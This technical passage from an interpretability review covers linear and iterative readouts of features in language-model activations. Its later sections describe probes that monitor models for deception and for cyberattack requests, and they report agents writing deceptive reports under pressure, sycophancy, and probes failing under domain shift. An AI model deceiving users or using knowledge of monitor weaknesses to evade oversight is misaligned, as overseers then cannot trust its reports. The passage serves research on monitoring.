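| 500 | 0.35 | 7,600 | 38 | 1.15 | 52 | 330 |

With 500 active features, even the best threshold makes about 380 errors per input. A detector that always answered "absent" would make 500.

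Storing more features harms the readout much less than activating more of them. If the layer stored ten million features and 50 were active, a threshold of 0.5 would give about 30 false positives per input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce that to 0.3, and the readout would miss only about one active feature in 8,000.

Weak features interfere less, because interference depends on squared strengths. For example, 500 features of strength 0.3 cause about as much interference as 45 features of strength 1.

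### A guarantee for typical inputs

Vompa gives a width that is enough for a linear readout to work with high probability. In this setting, the set of k active features is fixed first, with strengths of at most 1, and the feature directions are then drawn at random. For each feature, the probability that interference reaches ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding up these probabilities for all m features gives at most 2m exp(−dε²/2k). To keep this total below a failure probability δ, it is enough to have:

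d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With 50 active features, 100,000 stored features, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, a sufficient width is 400 × ln(20,000,000), or about 6,700 dimensions. At this width, there is at least a 99% chance that all 100,000 readings are within 0.5 of the true strengths. If every strength is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 then classifies every feature correctly.

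The required width is proportional to the number of active features, k, but grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features, m. Storing a billion features instead of 100,000 would raise the width from 6,700 to about 10,400, while having 500 active features instead of 50 would raise it to about 67,000.

The formula somewhat overestimates the width needed. Treating interference as normally distributed gives about 5,700 dimensions for the same example. Vompa compared such estimates with simulations of up to 24 active features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The estimates closely matched the measured failure rates when failures were rare. A better threshold reduces the required width further. With a threshold of 0.59, the readout makes a mistake on only about one input in 100 in 4,096 dimensions.

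The residual also contributes to the readout error. If we reserve a fifth of the permitted error for it, interference must stay below 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the required width rises to about 10,500 dimensions. The proof relies on feature directions being random and uniformly spread, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

### A guarantee for every input

There are about 10¹⁸⁵ combinations of 50 features out of 100,000. A readout that fails on 1% of these combinations fails on about 10¹⁸³ of them, and some of the failures are severe. In the running example, suppose one feature is absent and the 50 features whose directions line up best with its own are all active. Their cosines with it average about 0.056, so they add about 2.8 to its reading, or 25 standard deviations. About nine of them would be enough to push the reading past a threshold of 0.5.

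Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to work on every k-sparse input. They start with a simple sufficient condition. If every pair of feature directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features can change a reading by less than ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions satisfy this condition with probability at least 1 − δ when:

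d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For the same numbers as before, this is 20,000 × 27.6, or about 550,000 dimensions. The failure probability is now the chance that the random draw produces a pair of directions that overlap too much. If no pair does, the guarantee covers every input.

But 550,000 dimensions are more than the layer needs, because 100,000 would give each feature an orthogonal direction and eliminate interference. The construction saves dimensions only when there are more than about 630,000 features. For ten million features, it needs about 740,000 dimensions.

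Extending the typical-case calculation to every input shows where the second factor of k comes from. To cover all 10¹⁸⁵ combinations at once, we divide the 1% failure probability among them. This raises the logarithm from 16.8 to about 444, and the width to about 178,000 dimensions for features of strength 0 or 1. The logarithm of the number of combinations is roughly proportional to k, so the width grows roughly with k².

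### Why a linear readout cannot do much better

The Welch bound gives a short proof that this growth is unavoidable. Suppose each v_i · w_i is 1, and every reading must stay within 0.5 of the true strength for any 50 active features. Then for any readout direction, the 50 largest positive overlaps with other features must add up to less than 0.5, so every remaining positive overlap must be below 0.01. The same limits apply to the sizes of the negative overlaps.

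The squares of all these overlaps therefore add up to less than 10.5, because the 50 largest on each side contribute at most 0.25 per side and the rest contribute at most 100,000 × 0.01², or 10. But the Welch bound requires this sum to average at least (m − d)/d across the readout directions, which is 23.4 in 4,096 dimensions. So at least one readout direction must fail for some combination of 50 active features. Preventing such failures takes at least 8,700 dimensions, and this minimum approaches k²/ε², or 10,000, as the number of features grows.

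Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows with the number of stored features. The width must be at least some constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k), where the constant depends on ε. Their theorem applies when m is greater than 5k³/ε², which is 2.5 million features for the values used here. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the overlaps v_i · w_j in an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d.
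2. By a result that Noga Alon published in 2003, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then shows that there must be many such pairs. There are so many that some readout direction has overlaps larger than ε/k with at least 2k other features.
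4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. When those k features are active together, they cause more than ε of interference.

The proof doesn't require the readout direction to equal the feature direction, so changing the readout directions cannot avoid the near-quadratic growth.

### What a nonlinear decoder gains

Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, gives a much smaller width. According to the classical result, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover all the strengths exactly for every k-sparse input. Among all sets of strengths that would produce the activation, the decoder returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires the feature directions, and the result in this form assumes there is no residual.

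In the example, k ln(m/k) is 380. The result leaves open the constant that multiplies this number, but even a constant of ten would give a width below 4,096. The three guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Decoder | Inputs covered | Order of sufficient width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vompa | Linear | A fixed active set, with high probability | k log m | 6,700 |
| Garg and colleagues | Linear | Every k-sparse input | k² log m | 550,000 |
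| Compressed sensing | Nonlinear | Every k-sparse input | k log(m/k) | 380 times a constant |

These results are compatible. Vompa's guarantee needs less width than that of Garg and colleagues because it allows some combinations to fail. Compressed sensing covers every combination, but its decoder estimates all the strengths together, so it can account for interference that a fixed projection would leave in the reading. Shi and colleagues point out that seemingly contradictory bounds in this field often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error.

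### Why presence is easier to read than strength

The error limit of 0.5 is only suitable for deciding whether a feature is present. To measure strengths to within 0.1, the limit must be five times smaller. Since the required width is proportional to 1/ε², Vompa's formula gives about 168,000 dimensions instead of 6,700.

In the running example, even a single active feature of strength 1 gives the other features false readings with a typical size of at least 0.0153. These readings are errors in the strengths, but a threshold can discard all of them.

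Borobia and colleagues simulated this difference with 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions. With two active features, a threshold of 0.5 classified every feature correctly in at least 95% of trials, although the readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.088. Raising the threshold to 0.6 let the readout handle four active features instead of two.

However, a threshold doesn't remove the near-quadratic growth if the readout must work on every input. Garg and colleagues prove this for features of strength 0 or 1, with a separate threshold for each feature. If we scale the readout direction so that v_i · w_i is 1, the reading is 0 when no features are active and 1 when only feature i is active, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 1. But if the layer is too narrow, there are k other features whose overlaps with the readout direction all have the same sign and are each greater than 1/k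 in magnitude. When these k features are active, positive overlaps push the reading above 1 even if feature i is absent, and negative overlaps can pull it below 0 even if feature i is present.

If an absent feature has a higher reading than a present one, adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help. Together they form a function that never decreases, so the absent feature's output is still at least as high as the present one's.

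### How released dictionaries compare with random directions

Borobia and colleagues also measured how many features must be active to guarantee that some feature has no reliable linear readout. They did this for the 40 released sets of directions, or dictionaries, described earlier. Of these, 24 were SAE decoders and 16 were weight matrices from the layers of a language model.

The test is to look for two sets of activations, one with the feature and one without, such that a weighted average of one equals a weighted average of the other. If two such sets exist, no readout direction and threshold can classify all of their activations correctly. Otherwise, every reading in the first set would be above the threshold and every reading in the second below it, so the two averages would have different readings even though they are equal.

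Such sets exist when the other feature directions can add up to w_i with small coefficients. The leverage q_i, introduced earlier for the least-interference readout, measures how easily they can do this. The smallest possible sum of squared coefficients is q_i/(1 − q_i). For q_i up to one half, Borobia and colleagues prove that feature i has no reliable linear readout once the permitted number of active features reaches:

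1 + √((m − 1) q_i / (1 − q_i))

For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, q_i is about 0.041, and failure is guaranteed at about 67 active features.

Borobia and colleagues compared each of 40 released dictionaries with the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions. Every released dictionary reached guaranteed failure with 4 to 40 fewer active features than its random counterpart. The failure points of the released dictionaries ranged from 13 to 45 active features.

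A layer's position in the model affected interference more than the size of the dictionary did. In SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, increasing the number of features from about 5 to 85 times the number of dimensions raised excess interference only from 6.7% to 7.3%. In Qwen3-8B, the excess was 20% at layer 17 and 1.8% at the last layer. The position of the layers with the most interference varied between model families.

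Trained directions can allow more or fewer active features than random ones, depending on the loss used in training. Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks with 800 features in 400 dimensions and calculated the exact limits. In networks trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, every feature could be read out linearly with up to about ten features active, compared with eight for random directions. In networks trained on squared error, the limit was one active feature.

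The leverage test can also detect failure late. In one small network, it did not guarantee failure until 11 features were active, but the exact limit was about four. Its results for released dictionaries include feature directions that the SAE may never use, because Borobia and colleagues analysed the directions but not the activations.

Guaranteed failure means that the readout fails for at least one combination of features, however rare that combination is in text. The Pythia SAEs keep 64 features active on each input, well beyond the point at which failure is guaranteed. Failure is also guaranteed for random sets of directions of the same size at the numbers of active features the dictionaries were designed for, so only the difference between the dictionaries and the random sets is informative. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether earlier guaranteed failure leads to more mistakes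 in practice. The worst combinations may never appear in ordinary text, but deliberately chosen inputs can come much closer to them.

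## Using the other features to correct a reading

The neighbour from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.5 with the readout direction, so at strength 3 it adds 1.5 to the reading. Projecting the same activation onto the neighbour's own direction gives 3. Half of that is 1.5, so the neighbour accounts for the whole 1.5 and the feature is probably absent. This reasoning is called explaining away, because evidence for one feature should count for less once another active feature accounts for it.

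### Why one projection isn't enough

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates explaining away with rain and a sprinkler. Rain wets the lawn and the roof, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. The activation has one entry for lawn wetness and one for roof wetness. Rain adds (2, 3) to it, and the sprinkler adds (2, 0). Rain and the sprinkler are each present 10% of the time, and both entries contain random noise.

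Suppose the lawn's wetness is 2. If the roof's wetness is 1.5, halfway between wet and dry, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 29%. If the roof's wetness is 3, rain has a probability of 96% and the sprinkler has a probability of 3%. The projection onto the sprinkler's direction is the same in both cases because it depends only on the lawn.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that if a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection gives the correct probability for every activation. For example, with two features whose strengths are 0 or 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the log-odds that feature 1 is present are w_1 · h plus a constant, minus a correction. The correction is zero when feature 2 is clearly absent and w_1 · w_2 when it is clearly present. In between, it depends on w_2 · h, so a second projection is needed.

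The proof covers SAEs with a ReLU or JumpReLU, and gated SAEs with shared readout directions. It generalises a result of O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt on the "amortisation gap", the accuracy lost by using a fixed one-step encoder instead of working out the features separately for each activation.

The proof doesn't show that the gap is large. In the rain example, the best single projection gives the sprinkler a probability of 14% instead of 29% in the first case, and 6% instead of 3% in the second. With a cutoff of 50%, it would give the same yes-or-no answers as the exact calculation.

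### Three ways to decode features together

Three standard methods estimate all the strengths together. Each needs a list of feature directions and uses the residual, which here means the activation minus the contributions of the features estimated so far.

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, adds one feature at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Project the residual onto every feature direction, and choose the feature with the largest projection.
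3. Add this projection to the feature's strength, and subtract the feature's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the steps run out.

Iterative hard thresholding revises all the strengths at once:

1. Start with every strength at zero.
2. Project the residual onto every feature direction, multiply the results by a step size, and add them to the current strengths.
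3. Keep the k largest strengths and set the others to zero.
4. Recompute the residual and repeat.

With a step size of 1, the first round keeps the k largest projections. Later rounds can drop a feature that an earlier round kept by mistake.

The third method, LASSO, defines the best answer as the set of strengths that minimises

½ × (length of the residual)² + λ × (sum of the absolute strengths)

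One way to find it is to update the strengths as in iterative hard thresholding, but with a different third step. The new step moves every strength towards zero by the same small amount, stopping at zero, instead of keeping only the k largest. FISTA, used by the joint decoder of Barin-Pacela and colleagues described earlier, is a faster version of this procedure.

### One example that works and one that fails

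Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and w_3 = (0, 1). If only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Its projections onto the three directions are 1.2, 2 and 1.6, so a threshold of 0.5 marks all three features as present.

Matching pursuit selects feature 2 and subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves nothing, so its answer is exactly right. LASSO with λ = 0.1 gives feature 2 a strength of 1.9 and the others exactly zero. The reduction of 0.1 is the same shrinkage that affects SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

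Iterative hard thresholding gives the right answer after one round if k is 1. If k is 2 and the step size is 1, the first round also keeps feature 3, at strength 1.6. The reconstruction then overshoots, and the second round removes feature 3. It returns at 1.02 in the third round and 0.66 in the fifth, and gradually shrinks toward zero.

Now suppose features 1 and 3 are present at strength 1 and feature 2 is absent, which gives the activation (1, 1). The separate projections are 1, 1.4 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 again marks all three as present, which is wrong only for feature 2.

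Matching pursuit does worse. It chooses feature 2 first, at strength 1.4, which leaves a residual of (0.16, −0.12). Two more steps add 0.16 of feature 1 and −0.12 of feature 3, which makes the reconstruction perfect. But with the same threshold of 0.5, only feature 2 counts as present, so all three answers are wrong.

LASSO also fails. When λ is very small, it selects the exact reconstruction with the smallest total strength. The true strengths add up to 2, but 1.25 of feature 2 plus 0.25 of feature 1 also gives (1, 1) and totals only 1.5. Iterative hard thresholding with k = 2 and a step size of 1 reaches the same wrong answer.

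All three methods go wrong because feature 2's overlaps with the two present features, 0.6 and 0.8, add up to more than 1. Its projection of 1.4 is therefore higher than that of either present feature, so matching pursuit picks it first. In LASSO, each unit of feature 2 replaces 0.6 units of feature 1 and 0.8 units of feature 3, so one unit of strength takes the place of 1.4. In a layer with more dimensions, feature 2 could have an overlap of only 0.4 with each of the others. The sum would then be 0.8, and both matching pursuit and LASSO would find the right features. Whether overlaps cause errors therefore depends on their sum as well as on the largest one.

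In two dimensions, no method could identify the right answer in the second example from sparsity alone, because the right and wrong answers both use two features. More generally, Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that different k-sparse sets of strengths always produce different activations only if every group of 2k feature directions is linearly independent. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so here the condition holds only when k is 1.

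Knowing more about the strengths can help. If they were always 0 or 1, only features 1 and 3 together could produce (1, 1). But a decoder built on this assumption would get the first example wrong, because the closest it could come to (1.2, 1.6) is (1.6, 1.8), with all three features present.

### Removing the strongest features first

Joint decoding is especially useful when a few features are much stronger than the rest. In the running example, one feature of strength 64 raised the standard deviation of the interference to 1 and hid every feature of strength 1. Matching pursuit would choose the strong feature first, estimate its strength to within about 0.11, and subtract its contribution. The standard deviation of the interference would then return to 0.11, and the other features would again be about nine standard deviations from zero.

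Vompa tested iterative decoding by building it into SAEs. One SAE started from a TopK encoder's output and refined it by iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes. Another used matching pursuit as its encoder. On artificial data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and up to about 50 active at once, Vompa reports that the refinement recovered features that a one-step readout could not. This data was far more crowded than the layer in the running example, so there was more interference to remove.

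Nobody knows the true features of a trained model, so for Qwen3-4B and the vision model CLIP, Vompa measured how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. Every SAE used up to 32 features per activation. The averages over three training runs were:

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
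| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Iterative thresholding, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Iterative thresholding, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Iterative thresholding, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every iterative encoder did better than TopK. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds of iterative thresholding made almost no difference, and eight or sixteen rounds made the loss worse, but matching pursuit more than halved the rise in loss. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to the language model's very unequal feature strengths, which make it better to subtract the outliers first. On CLIP, where strengths are more even, the two iterative methods performed similarly.

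Variance explained would not have helped to choose between the encoders on Qwen3-4B, because it was about 99.9% for all of them. A few very strong features probably account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct them well, miss many weaker ones, and still get a nearly perfect score.

### Learning directions for matching pursuit

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) had earlier developed the matching-pursuit SAE to find features that form hierarchies. They tested it on 20 artificial features. Eleven were general, and the other nine were more specific, with three under each of three general features. The specific features overlapped one another but were orthogonal to the general ones.

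An ordinary ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest readings across a batch of inputs, both showed the absorption described earlier, merging specific features with their general ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of features, kept the levels separate but distorted the overlaps among the specific features. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps when the specific features overlapped only moderately, but it too was less accurate when they overlapped strongly.

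On four vision models, matching pursuit also reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs for the same number of active features. Costa and colleagues then used the Babel function to measure the overlaps between feature directions. For a given group size, it is the largest sum of absolute overlaps between one direction and a group of others. In the three-direction example, it is 1.4 for groups of two.

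The matching-pursuit SAEs had higher sums over all their directions than the other SAEs, but lower sums among the features they selected together. Researchers should therefore be careful about using a single direction from such an SAE as an ordinary probe. The SAE's encoder subtracts the features it has already chosen, but a single projection includes the interference from all of them.

Costa and colleagues don't claim that their SAE is a better design in general. They warn that matching pursuit may be brittle under extreme noise, because it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. The other SAEs also failed in those conditions.

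### Does explaining away improve detection?

Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, an SAE with no encoder that estimates the probability that each feature is present. In each round, the projection of the activation onto a feature's direction raises or lowers that feature's log-odds. Other features whose directions overlap positively with the feature's direction lower its log-odds, in proportion to the overlap and to their own current probabilities. Similarly, when the grass is wet, a higher probability of rain makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

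They compared it with other SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, of which each SAE could learn 4,096. Putting the same features into fewer dimensions made their directions overlap more. This table gives the average agreement between learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect:

| SAE | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
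| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Matching pursuit hardly got worse as the overlap increased, but it beat all the one-step SAEs only at the highest overlap. BeFOND scored 0.81 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 384. In a separate test with 256 dimensions, it scored 0.28 when features could not interact and 0.69 when they could suppress one another. This is good evidence that explaining away helps an SAE learn overlapping directions, at least on artificial data.

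The improvement in detection was much smaller on a real model. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 524,288 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in 113 tasks. BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best one-step SAE trained on the same amount of data. With five features per task, the differences were smaller, and the ranking of the methods depended on the measure and the size of the SAE.

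BeFOND had a clearer lead in a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing others, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.75 for the best one-step SAE trained on the same data. Iteration alone can't explain BeFOND's results, because another iterative SAE did worse than the one-step SAEs on both tests, with 75.1% accuracy and a score of 0.69. That SAE used a standard learning rule, while BeFOND's rule compensates for some features appearing rarely.

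Other studies have also found that better reconstruction doesn't always come with better detection. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2025 LessWrong post by David Chanin, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. It found that matching pursuit improved reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B but produced features that were worse for classifying texts than those of one-step SAEs. Chanin recommended against it as a first choice for practical interpretability. Vafaii and colleagues also cite Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), who applied extra rounds of refinement to trained SAEs. This improved the reconstructions but hardly changed the classification scores of BatchTopK SAEs. On Pythia-160M, though, iterative inference made the features more selective and generally more effective for interventions.

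Barin-Pacela and colleagues got a more encouraging result on the smaller Pythia-70M. Their joint decoder, using directions it had learned itself, was the only method trained without labels that classified texts better than a probe on the raw activations.

### What the correction costs

Joint decoding takes much more computation than a projection. In the running example, reading one feature takes 4,096 multiplications, and reading all 100,000 features takes about 410 million. Matching pursuit repeats all 100,000 projections at every step, so finding 50 features takes about 20 billion multiplications. Vompa's matching-pursuit encoder needed roughly 16 times as much computation as the TopK encoder, and BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

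The feature directions also have to be accurate, because an error in a strong feature's direction leaves part of that feature in the residual. Suppose the estimated direction of the feature of strength 64 has a cosine of 0.99 with the true one. Subtracting the feature along the estimated direction then leaves an error of length 9, which raises the standard deviation of the interference from 0.11 to 0.18. With a cosine of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.45, so a feature of strength 1 is only about two standard deviations from zero. This fits the earlier finding of Barin-Pacela and colleagues that joint decoding helped little when it used an SAE's inaccurate directions.

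A missing direction can cause errors that don't show up in the residual. If the list in the three-direction example leaves out feature 2, matching pursuit decomposes (1.2, 1.6) into 1.6 of feature 3 and 1.2 of feature 1. Neither feature is present in the input, but the reconstruction is perfect, so no measure of reconstruction quality would reveal the mistake.

A researcher who wants to read only one feature can avoid much of the computation by correcting only for a few known neighbours. For the neighbour from the start of this section, always applying the correction is equivalent to using a tilted readout direction, as described earlier, and increases random noise by about 15%. Applying it only when the neighbour's reading is high avoids the extra noise on most texts, but the researcher then has to choose and test a second threshold.

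## Checking a readout in a language model

The examples so far began with a known list of features, so it was always clear when a reading was wrong. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model. A researcher has to compare the readings with labels that come from outside the model, such as a person's judgement that a text is in French. Six checks each support a different conclusion:

1. Test the readout on labelled texts that played no part in building it. A good score means that the readout can recover the property from texts of that kind.
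2. Calculate the error rates at the frequency the property will have in use. This gives the share of alarms that will be correct.
3. Test it on texts that lack the property but share its vocabulary or topic. If it still works, it probably isn't just reading the topic.
4. Test it on a different kind of text. A good score supports using the readout there, though not on every other kind.
5. Repeat the procedure with random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained model. If these score much worse, the result depends on the chosen direction, the labels and the model's training.
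6. Change the activation along the feature's direction and measure the output. An effect larger than that of a random change means that later layers respond to the direction.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by their strength. A probe alone can support only the weaker claims, such as that the activations contain the feature. Explaining how the network uses the feature also requires an intervention.

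### Testing on held-out labels

A 500-token text gives 500 activations at every layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a way to pool the readings into one score. The researcher should make both choices without looking at the test texts. Those texts should come from different documents, because passages from one article share a topic and style.

Several teams have recently built readouts for monitoring language models. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tried to detect deceptive responses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how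 far a chatbot had drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Their basic designs were:

| Study | Model read | Direction | Layer | Pooling over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Logistic regression | 20 | Mean, without the last five tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | Logistic regression | 27 | Maximum |
| Kramár and colleagues, simplest probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logistic regression | A middle layer | Mean |
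| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Difference of means | Middle | Mean over each response |

Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same dataset, for each of ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. Each of those nine therefore has a direction that separates the two kinds of response almost perfectly, but the direction may differ between datasets.

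*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used held-out tests to compare models of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to between 1 and 256 neurons. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average. The number needed fell with size for programming languages and facts about people, for example, but changed little for parts of speech and compound words.

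A low score can also come from bad labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a standard set of sentences people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. One SAE feature had an AUROC of only 0.76 on the original labels, but it was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences the vote had relabelled. The texts on which a readout and the labels disagree are worth reading before deciding which is wrong.

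### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks and the activation at the last token of each text, mostly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For the ordinary probes, they fitted logistic regression or one of four other standard classifiers to the raw activations.

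For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

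The comparison depended heavily on how good the ordinary probes were. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2% of the time. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the SAE probes each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token, and the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens.

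Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on datasets related to safety. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant's group compared SAE probes using many tokens with ordinary probes using one, which may explain the difference. The text-classification tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, described earlier, fit the negative result. SAEs can still help with detection when nobody has labelled any texts, because they can supply candidate directions. But a researcher with labels should always fit an ordinary probe too.

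### Error rates at the expected frequency

Suppose a feature is present in one input in 10,000, and a readout detects 95% of those inputs with a false-positive rate of 1%. A million inputs include 100 with the feature, and the readout detects 95 of them. The other 999,900 inputs produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106.

This problem does not show up in the AUROC. If the readings for texts with the feature and texts without it were both normally distributed with the same spread, this readout would have an AUROC of about 0.9975. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct in use, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

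It can be hard to guess how often a feature will occur in use. Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under various kinds of pressure, and had a language model judge whether the agents' reports were deceptive. The judge found deception in about 25% of the conclusively judged runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of those by Claude Opus 5. If a deception readout had the same error rates on both models, its alarms would be much more likely to be correct for Gemini than for Claude.

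They also trained a probe to detect false statements in the reports. On runs by Gemini models, its AUROC was 0.979, but the detection rate depended strongly on the threshold:

| False positives per neutral turn | Runs with false statements detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

Only 37 of the test runs contained false statements, so these detection rates are rough. The first, 7 out of 37, is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 34%.

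The two columns also use different units, with the false-positive rate given per turn and the detection rate per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure, but a researcher who wants to flag whole runs needs to measure the false-positive rate per run.

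Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. They gave false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because nearly all requests are harmless. At that threshold, their simplest probe wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary requests in the test data and missed 13.7% of short attack requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 123 flagged requests would be an attack.

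One remedy is to use the readout as a first filter, since it takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues accepted a more complex probe's answer when its score was very high or very low, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the rest, which was about 8% of requests. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainties were wide.

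### Texts that resemble the feature

Hard negatives are texts that lack the feature but resemble texts that have it. The simplest Gemini probe had a false-positive rate of 11.4% on harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a well-known data breach happened. This was about eleven times its rate on ordinary requests. A test without such questions would not have shown this difference.

The right hard negatives depend on what else the direction might represent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the texts without the feature are all names of non-politicians, the probe may have learned to detect anything political. If they are random words, it may have learned to detect people. The test needs both names of non-politicians and political texts that don't name a politician.

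Random comparison texts can make a poor match look good. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of all its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

Precision and recall can suggest what a readout detects. One neuron responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, so its recall for passive verbs was high and its precision low. This pattern can mean that the model represents something broader than the label, or that several unrelated features share the neuron.

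Matched pairs give tighter control. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by presenting 948 situations to a model under four system prompts. The activations for two prompts in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, nearly the same as for one prompt in two situations. The system prompt's effect was therefore small compared with the activation, and subtracting the activation for a neutral prompt in the same situation removed the situation's contribution.

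Pairs do not control for the wording of the prompt. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of writing training texts about the same false facts, using directions for eight character traits in Qwen3.6-27B. These directions had separated held-out examples perfectly. One set of texts had a higher sycophancy reading for every fact, but a model had generated that set from a prompt to assert each claim without qualification, which is already a compliant attitude. As the paper acknowledges, the readings may reflect this framing instead of any misalignment that the texts cause.

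Some accidental differences have nothing to do with meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The probes read the last token, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

### A change of domain

A readout can pass all these tests and still fail on another kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The English test was correct, but the natural label, "mentions a living room", was too broad.

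Natarajan and colleagues found a larger failure in their deception probes. They trained their standard probe on short factual statements, each paired with an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets of more realistic deception. It was 0.984 on one dataset where the model had explicit instructions to lie, but 0.374 on one where the model was under pressure to misstate facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means honest responses usually had higher readings than deceptive ones.

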